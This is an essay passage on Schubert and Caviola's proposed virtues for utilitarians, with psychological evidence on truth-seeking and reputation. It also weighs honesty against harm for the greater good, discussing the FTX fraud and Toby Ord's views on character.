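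Determination means sustaining effort over a whole career, not working as many hours as possible. Schubert and Caviola expect young people who choose a career for utilitarian reasons to have their greatest impact several decades later, in senior positions. Someone who works 60 hours a week for five years and then burns out has worked about 15,600 hours and never reaches those positions, while someone who works 40 hours a week for thirty years has worked about 62,400.

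Whether persistence is a virtue also depends on what someone persists in. If a project does harm, a determined person does more harm than a lazy one. Schubert and Caviola largely avoid this problem by tying determination to utilitarian *principles*, so a determined utilitarian should drop a project that turns out to be mistaken. In practice, it is hard to tell whether you are giving up because of the evidence or because you are tired. Feedback is also often poor, since donors may keep funding a project that achieves little. So determination is valuable mainly in people who are already good at truth-seeking. You can combine the two by deciding in advance which results would make you stop.

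### Can people acquire these traits?

Schubert and Caviola use the effective altruism community to show that people can develop these virtues. Its members praise truth-seeking and determination, and they collaborate relatively well. Since people care about what their peers admire, this praise plausibly encourages members to develop these traits. But the community may also attract people who already have them, and Schubert recommends that utilitarians both cultivate truth-seeking and recruit truth-seekers. Recruitment can make a community more effective without changing anyone's character, so it doesn't help a reader who wants to become less biased.

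The evidence on truth-seeking is inconclusive. Schubert and Caviola cite a study by Matti Wilks and colleagues of people who had pledged at least 10% of their income through the organisation Giving What We Can. On a five-point scale of actively open-minded thinking, the pledgers averaged 4.17 and the general public 3.65. The scale measures how people think one *ought* to reason, although other research found that high scorers also gather more information before making estimates. The pledgers may have become more open-minded after joining, or they may have joined because they were already open-minded. In the 2022 trait survey, open-minded students were hardly more likely than others to agree with effective altruism when they first read about it, which is slight evidence against the second explanation. But the survey included only 96 students, and open-minded people may be more likely to stay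 after joining.

Law and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation. They found that the effective altruists generally had higher reasoning ability, but they compared existing groups, so the difference could have existed before people joined or developed afterwards. To find out which, researchers would have to test people before they join and again some years later, alongside similar people who never join.

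When Schubert and Caviola presented the preprint in 2021, Schubert said they were in the early stages of an empirical project on the virtues. That project produced the scales for expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus. In their 2024 book, they write that they have not yet studied the psychological structure of collaborativeness and determination, or whether these traits predict involvement in effective altruism, and that the two may not be separate traits. The case for including them still rests on general research about obstacles and on observation of one community.

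Experiments on teaching are only partly encouraging. Schubert and Caviola taught people the principle of choosing the option that saves more lives, and most agreed with it in the examples they saw. But in new donation tasks that didn't mention the principle, they were no more likely than others to choose the more effective option. Moral arguments can at least change a single decision. In a study by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, people who could give away up to $10 gave $2.58 on average without an argument, and between $3.32 and $3.98 after reading one of five arguments for giving. Neither experiment involved the months of practice that developing a lasting trait would probably take.

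Practice may not be enough either without good feedback. *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue* discusses the view that virtues are skills. If that is right, people can acquire them only where they get plenty of practice with quick, clear and accurate feedback. It is basically impossible to become an expert at picking stocks because stock pickers, unlike drivers, don't get such feedback. Choosing a cause or a career looks more like picking stocks than driving. Collaborativeness may be easier to learn, because colleagues often tell you quickly when you are difficult to work with.

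### Should kindness be on the list?

One reader of the preprint wanted kindness at the top of the list because it would make the other virtues easier to acquire. The reader argued that frequent small acts of kindness, done without calculation, prepare people for larger and more calculated ones. Such acts are easy to practise and encourage others to be kind, and the reader thought they also restore the giver's emotional energy. The reader suggested that everyday kindness might do more good than anything else, but accepted that it should take up only part of one's resources.

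Kindness is probably easier to acquire than truth-seeking, but its effect on the other virtues is less clear. In the 2022 survey, people with more empathic concern, which is close to kindness, scored much higher on expansive altruism but no higher on effectiveness-focus. Law and colleagues did find that empathy predicted more effective helping, but in some of their measures the more effective option also helped more distant people, so empathetic people may have chosen it out of concern for strangers. On this evidence, kindness may help people care about those far away, but it probably won't make them better at choosing between charities.

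Schubert and Caviola already count kindness among the ordinary virtues that utilitarians need, and their list includes only traits that common sense morality doesn't emphasise enough. The reader could accept that distinction and still be right that many people should start with kindness.

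## Honesty, integrity and harm for the greater good

Schubert and Caviola adopt kindness, honesty and trustworthiness from common sense morality. They need to justify this, because utilitarianism doesn't forbid lying or stealing as such. Philosophers often test the theory with trolley problems, in which you can save five people from a runaway trolley by killing one. Schubert and Caviola are more interested in choices people actually face, such as whether an employee should steal money to give to the poor, or whether a fundraiser should exaggerate a charity's results to attract donations.

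Their argument against such acts runs roughly as follows:

1. The gain from breaking the norm is easy to see. The fundraiser can count the extra donations.
2. The costs are harder to see. People take precautions against theft and fraud, which use up resources. Those who discover the lie trust the fundraiser less, and a bad reputation makes it harder to do good later.
3. Someone weighing up the act will therefore tend to underestimate the costs.
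4. When people count the costs in full, they usually exceed the gain, so utilitarians should normally keep to the norm.

The last step is the hardest to establish, since nobody has measured how much trust a typical exaggeration destroys. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms*, an essay from a fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compares trust to a shared water supply. A little rubbish does no noticeable harm, so everyone has a reason to dump theirs, and together they ruin the water. This explains why communities need norms against lying, but a utilitarian considering one lie has to ask how much damage that lie adds, which may be very little.

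The essay also describes a harm from lying that doesn't depend on trust. If a fundraiser is wrong about a charity and lies to donors, they can't look at the reasoning and find the mistake, as they could if the fundraiser were honest. Everyone who believes the lie then repeats the mistake with their own money.

### How people judge those who would harm for the greater good

Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) tested the claim about reputation more directly in *The costs of being consequentialist*, a psychology paper reporting four studies with 2,086 people. In the largest, 953 participants learned how another person had judged a moral dilemma. Some dilemmas were about instrumental harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, or giving lab assistants potentially deadly injections to find out which substance was a vaccine. Others involved a choice between helping a relative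 and helping a larger number of strangers. For example, a grandmother could spend $500 on repairing her grandson's car or on polio vaccinations in poor countries.

Participants rated the other person on seven-point scales. They also decided how much of 30 cents to send that person, knowing that the researchers would double the money and that the other person could return some of it or none.

| | Rejects the harm | Endorses the harm | Favours the relative | Favours the strangers |
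|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and trustworthy | 5.55 | 4.37 | 5.10 | 5.04 |
| Loyal | 5.54 | 4.19 | 5.95 | 4.50 |
| Would make a good friend | 5.59 | 4.31 | 5.39 | 4.78 |
| Would make a good president | 4.33 | 3.97 | 4.08 | 4.46 |
| Cents sent | 20.1 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.6 |

People who endorsed instrumental harm did worse on every measure. But the financial penalty was only about three cents and came from the vaccine dilemma alone. In the next study, 485 people played a prisoner's dilemma. Of those whose partner had rejected the harm, 73% cooperated, compared with 57% of those whose partner had endorsed it. The last study changed the wording so that neither side acknowledged the opposing arguments. People who endorsed the harm still seemed less moral, but no longer less competent or less suitable as a boss or president.

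This distrust may be undeserved. Everett and colleagues found no evidence that participants who rejected the harm were more cooperative themselves. But even an undeserved bad reputation makes it harder to raise money or recruit colleagues.

The results support Schubert and Caviola only in part. Participants judged someone who had harmed nobody, based on what that person said about an extreme case. A utilitarian who follows common sense norms and would never harm anyone can therefore still lose trust by honestly answering a question about trolleys. The studies also didn't test lying or stealing, and attitudes to killing may not predict attitudes to lying well. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, cite earlier research in which people who would sacrifice one person to save several were no more willing than others to approve of beneficial lies.

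### Two kinds of utilitarian tendency

Kahane's team, which included Caviola, created the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale because trolley problems measure only one side of utilitarianism. They started with 94 statements, and eleven philosophers, including Peter Singer, commented on them. After revising the list, they gave 77 statements to 960 people and used statistical analysis to find which answers went together. The final scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

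Five of the nine items on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measure impartial beneficence, which is concern for everyone's well-being without favouritism. One example in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* is that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need if you could donate it to causes that help others effectively. The other four measure acceptance of instrumental harm. According to *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (2025), three of these concern harming some people to benefit more people, and one concerns temporary political oppression for the sake of people's well-being.

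In the general public, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were independent. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, while people with more psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, the two were closely correlated, presumably because philosophers notice that one principle implies both. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, reports that answers to trolley problems correlate with instrumental harm scores but have no reliable link with impartial beneficence.

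Someone can care deeply about distant strangers and still be very reluctant to hurt anyone. This makes Schubert and Caviola's advice psychologically realistic, since utilitarians can cultivate impartial concern without becoming comfortable with harm. It also suggests that a community of utilitarians should be wary of recruits drawn to the theory mainly because it permits harm.

### When one member lies

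Dishonesty does more harm when the liar belongs to a group. In *Considering Considerateness* (2017), Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt argued that people in a community of do-gooders affect more than their own reputation. How they treat each other affects how well they trust one another and work together, and how they treat outsiders affects how outsiders see everyone in the group. Such communities may therefore need to be much more considerate than common sense morality requires. The three also accept, in an extract on the website Giving Compass, that considerateness has downsides and that people should sometimes not be considerate.

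In the 2018 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Robert Wiblin illustrated the idea with communities of 10 and 100 people, and Schubert broadly agreed. As an invented example, suppose that one member's exaggeration brings in $10,000, but every member loses $300 in future support when donors find out. A community of 10 would lose $3,000 in support and still gain $7,000 overall, while a community of 100 would lose $30,000 in support and end up $20,000 worse off. With these figures, the lie causes a net loss in any community of 34 or more members.

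The calculation assumes that each member loses as much in the large community as in the small one. But outsiders learn less about the other members from one liar among 100 people than from one among ten. If the loss fell to $30 each in the larger community, the total would still be $3,000 and the lie would still pay. Wiblin's version is more convincing when outsiders treat the liar as typical of the group, which they are most likely to do if the liar is famous.

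Another of Schubert's arguments for caution is that a good reputation is easier to lose than to regain. An honest community can become less scrupulous later, but a community known for lying will struggle to become trusted. People who are unsure how much honesty matters should therefore stay honest, since they can still change course later.

Some readers of *Considering Considerateness* took it as a plea for niceness, and Schubert regretted the title. He had meant that people should follow norms, and he thinks honesty should usually take priority when it conflicts with niceness. If an adviser thinks a founder's project is worthless but says nothing, the founder avoids some pain but may then waste years on it. Effective altruists also ask donors to rely on their estimates, so they have particular reason to be strict about accuracy. Schubert would set stricter standards for evidence and honesty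 than the rest of society does, but adopt society's norms for most everyday matters, where inventing better ones isn't worth the effort.

One reader pointed out that people can exploit a community's concern for its reputation. Someone might loudly threaten to leave over something minor, for instance, and members anxious to seem considerate may give in. Putting honesty above niceness helps because it lets members say that a complaint is unreasonable.

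### Secret harms and very large payoffs

If nobody ever finds out about a theft, it doesn't lead people to take precautions or lose trust. The thief still harms the victim, but the rest of the argument against stealing no longer seems to apply. Henry Sidgwick accepted this in the nineteenth century, writing that it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly.

In practice, people can't be sure that a secret will last. The founders of GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, once promoted it online without revealing their connection to it. People found out, and GiveWell had to publish an apology and write to all its donors. As *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* notes, GiveWell's openness afterwards reduced the damage but didn't undo it.

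A small error in estimating the chance of discovery can change whether a lie seems worth telling. Suppose a lie would raise $10,000 and exposure would cost $500,000. The lie has a positive expected value only if the chance of exposure is below 2%. Someone who estimates the chance at 1% will go ahead, but if it is actually 5%, the expected cost of exposure is $25,000 and the expected net loss is $15,000. Few people can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, especially when they want the money.

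The other difficult case is when breaking a norm would do a great deal of good. Schubert conceded in the interview that the benefits "can be very large", but his example was much milder than fraud. He imagined the philosopher Nick Bostrom declining to write letters of recommendation to protect his research time, and then doubted whether that was inconsiderate at all.

Suppose that ten times in a career, someone estimates that breaking a serious norm would do 100 units of good. One of the estimates is right. In the other nine cases, the person has missed something, and breaking the norm would do 30 units of harm. Acting on all ten estimates gives a total of 100 − 270 = −170 units, while never breaking the norm gives 0. Following the firm rule gives the better result, even though it forbids one act that would have done good.

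But if the one good act were worth 1,000 units, trusting the estimates would come out 730 units ahead. So hidden costs and biased estimates can't justify an absolute rule by arithmetic alone. They are still a reason to be suspicious of exceptionally high estimates, which are more likely than modest ones to contain a mistake. Schemes with enormous payoffs often also risk enormous losses.

A better reason for a firm rule is that people's trust in you depends on what they think you *would* do. If your colleagues knew that you would deceive them for a large enough benefit, they would have to wonder whether the benefit was large enough this time. You could hide this exception from them, but then you would already be deceiving them. To be trusted without deceit, you have to be someone who doesn't look for exceptions.

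This still allows exceptions to prevent real catastrophes, such as lying to a murderer about where the victim is hiding. Many people who reject utilitarianism would also break a moral rule in such a case. Utilitarians who followed such a firm rule would stay close to common sense morality in almost everything they do, though for different reasons.

### Did the conclusion come first?

On the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2021, Spencer Greenberg said that many self-described utilitarians in the effective altruism community seem to object to lying almost impulsively. He wondered whether they had worked out from first principles that utilitarianism favours honesty, or liked honesty already and were "backfilling" the reasons.

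Schubert agreed that this could be happening, but said that these are reflective people, so the burden of proof is on critics who say they aren't really utilitarians. Their honesty also seems to work well, and the criticism would be stronger if someone could show that they would do more good by behaving differently. He added that utilitarians had made this mistake before, by arguing that their theory requires only what any decent person would do. He rejects that conclusion because he thinks utilitarianism requires much more than common sense does when it comes to helping people in the distant future and seeking the truth.

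This shows that Schubert doesn't use utilitarianism to defend everything he was brought up to believe, but he may still have liked honesty before he had a case for it. That matters less than whether the case is good, but people tend to examine a conclusion less carefully when they already like it, and nobody has measured most of the harms in this argument.

We can check for backfilling by seeing whether utilitarians apply the reputation argument when it goes against them. *Does Maximizing Good Make People Look Bad?* reports seven studies in which donors who weighed cost-effectiveness seemed less moral, and less desirable as partners, than donors who empathised with the recipients. Impartiality can also put people off. In the study by Everett and colleagues, people who favoured strangers over a relative seemed less loyal and less suitable as friends, though better suited to be president. *The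 Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,378 people, in which participants cooperated less with an impartial helper than with a partial one because the impartial helper seemed less warm.

Two of Schubert and Caviola's six virtues, effectiveness-focus and moral expansiveness, can damage a person's reputation, as lying can. If a bad impression were enough to rule out a trait, utilitarians would have to give up these virtues along with lying. Schubert and Caviola can answer that the virtues bring much larger gains. Exaggerating a charity's results might double its donations for a while, but choosing a better charity can do many times as much good. This answer is consistent, but it depends on how much charities differ in the good they do.

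### The middle way

In their middle way, Schubert and Caviola reject the view, which they associate with the philosophers John Stuart Mill and Peter Railton, that utilitarianism agrees with common sense morality on almost everything. Railton argued in 1984 that people who want the best consequences may do better by relying on ordinary loves and loyalties than by constantly calculating. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill replied to the complaint that the theory expects too much of people. He wrote that only one person in a thousand ever has the power to do good on a large scale, and that everyone else need only consider the few people their actions affect.

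Mill's premise may have been reasonable in 1861, but it no longer holds for anyone who can donate to a malaria charity, because an ordinary donor can now save the life of someone they will never meet. Common sense morality developed among people who mostly affected their neighbours, and it gives little guidance on choosing between charities on other continents.

This also helps to explain why Schubert and Caviola follow common sense about harming people but not about helping them. If you lie to your neighbours, they find out and complain, and over many generations communities learn the harm lying does. But the people you fail to help by giving to a useless charity abroad never complain to you. People have therefore had much more opportunity to correct common-sense mistakes about lying than about giving.

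### After FTX

In November 2022, a little over a year after Schubert and Caviola published their preprint, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruist causes and the movement's best-known member. FTX had used its customers' deposits to prop up his trading firm, and a year after the collapse a jury convicted him of fraud. The fraud was a secret harm with a potentially huge payoff, so it combined the two hardest cases for the argument.

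Toby Ord discussed the collapse in his opening talk at the 2023 EA Global conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. He said that Bankman-Fried had been a committed utilitarian before he heard of effective altruism, and that it increasingly seemed he had been a naive one. Ord thought Bankman-Fried knew the standard warnings against act-by-act calculation and dismissed them as soft. He also said that nobody fully understood Bankman-Fried's motives, which might have included greed, vanity or shame.

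The FTX case is weak evidence that naive utilitarianism leads to fraud, since plenty of people commit fraud without any moral theory. It is better evidence that one member can harm a whole community. Effective altruists who had nothing to do with FTX lost funding and public trust, and the movement's size didn't protect them, because the wrongdoer was its most famous member.

Ord recommended staying close to common sense morality and discussing any departure from it with friends and critics before acting. He also warned against maximising. If you can save 1, 99 or 100 lives, the important thing is to avoid saving only one, and a theory on which saving 99 is wrong obscures this. Pushing for the last few per cent is also dangerous, because people may sacrifice everything that their goal leaves out. But Schubert and Caviola treat settling for "good enough" as an obstacle that determination should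 overcome. The two views are compatible if Schubert and Caviola object to settling for one life and Ord accepts settling for 99, but utilitarians who are proud of their determination may find it hard to stop at 99.

Ord's list of virtues overlaps only partly with Schubert and Caviola's. It includes determination, patience and prudence, which help people achieve any aim, and generosity, compassion, humility, integrity and honesty, which affect how they treat others. He thought effective altruists paid too little attention to integrity, by which he meant living up to your professed values even when nobody is watching. Integrity lets other people trust your actions, just as honesty lets them trust your words. Schubert and Caviola would count integrity among the ordinary virtues, and they treat humility as part of truth-seeking.

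Ord proposed a simple model, with illustrative numbers, in which character multiplies the impact of a person's work by between −5 and +5, and typically by 1. An exceptionally good character could make someone five times as effective as usual, which is far less than the hundredfold gain that Schubert and Caviola expect from choosing better ways to help. But character can also make the multiplier negative. A project that would normally do 100 units of good would do 300 with a multiplier of 3, but would do 200 units of harm with a multiplier of −2.

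On this model, ordinary virtues matter more as people become more effective, because someone with a bad character can do a hundred times as much damage with a project a hundred times as large. So a person could have all six of Schubert and Caviola's virtues to a high degree and still be dangerous if they lack honesty. Treating the six as a complete set of priorities would be a serious mistake.

Some people who responded to the talk thought Ord had chosen the wrong subject. One pointed out that societies don't try to stop crime just by encouraging good character, and that people had reportedly seen signs of Bankman-Fried's bad character without preventing the disaster. This critic wanted effective altruist leaders to discuss governance, meaning the rules and oversight that limit what powerful people can do. Ord replied that he didn't consider character the most important improvement either,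 but had chosen it because he knew the subject and everyone in the audience could work on it.

The critic's point follows from Schubert and Caviola's own premises. If people's estimates are biased in favour of their own schemes, an independent board or auditor can check them better than they can check themselves. An auditor can find out whether customers' deposits are missing without knowing anything about the chief executive's motives. But founders who don't want independent directors can often avoid appointing them. Donors and potential employees then have only the founder's character to judge by, and Ord advised them not to join or vouch for the projects of people they have doubts about.
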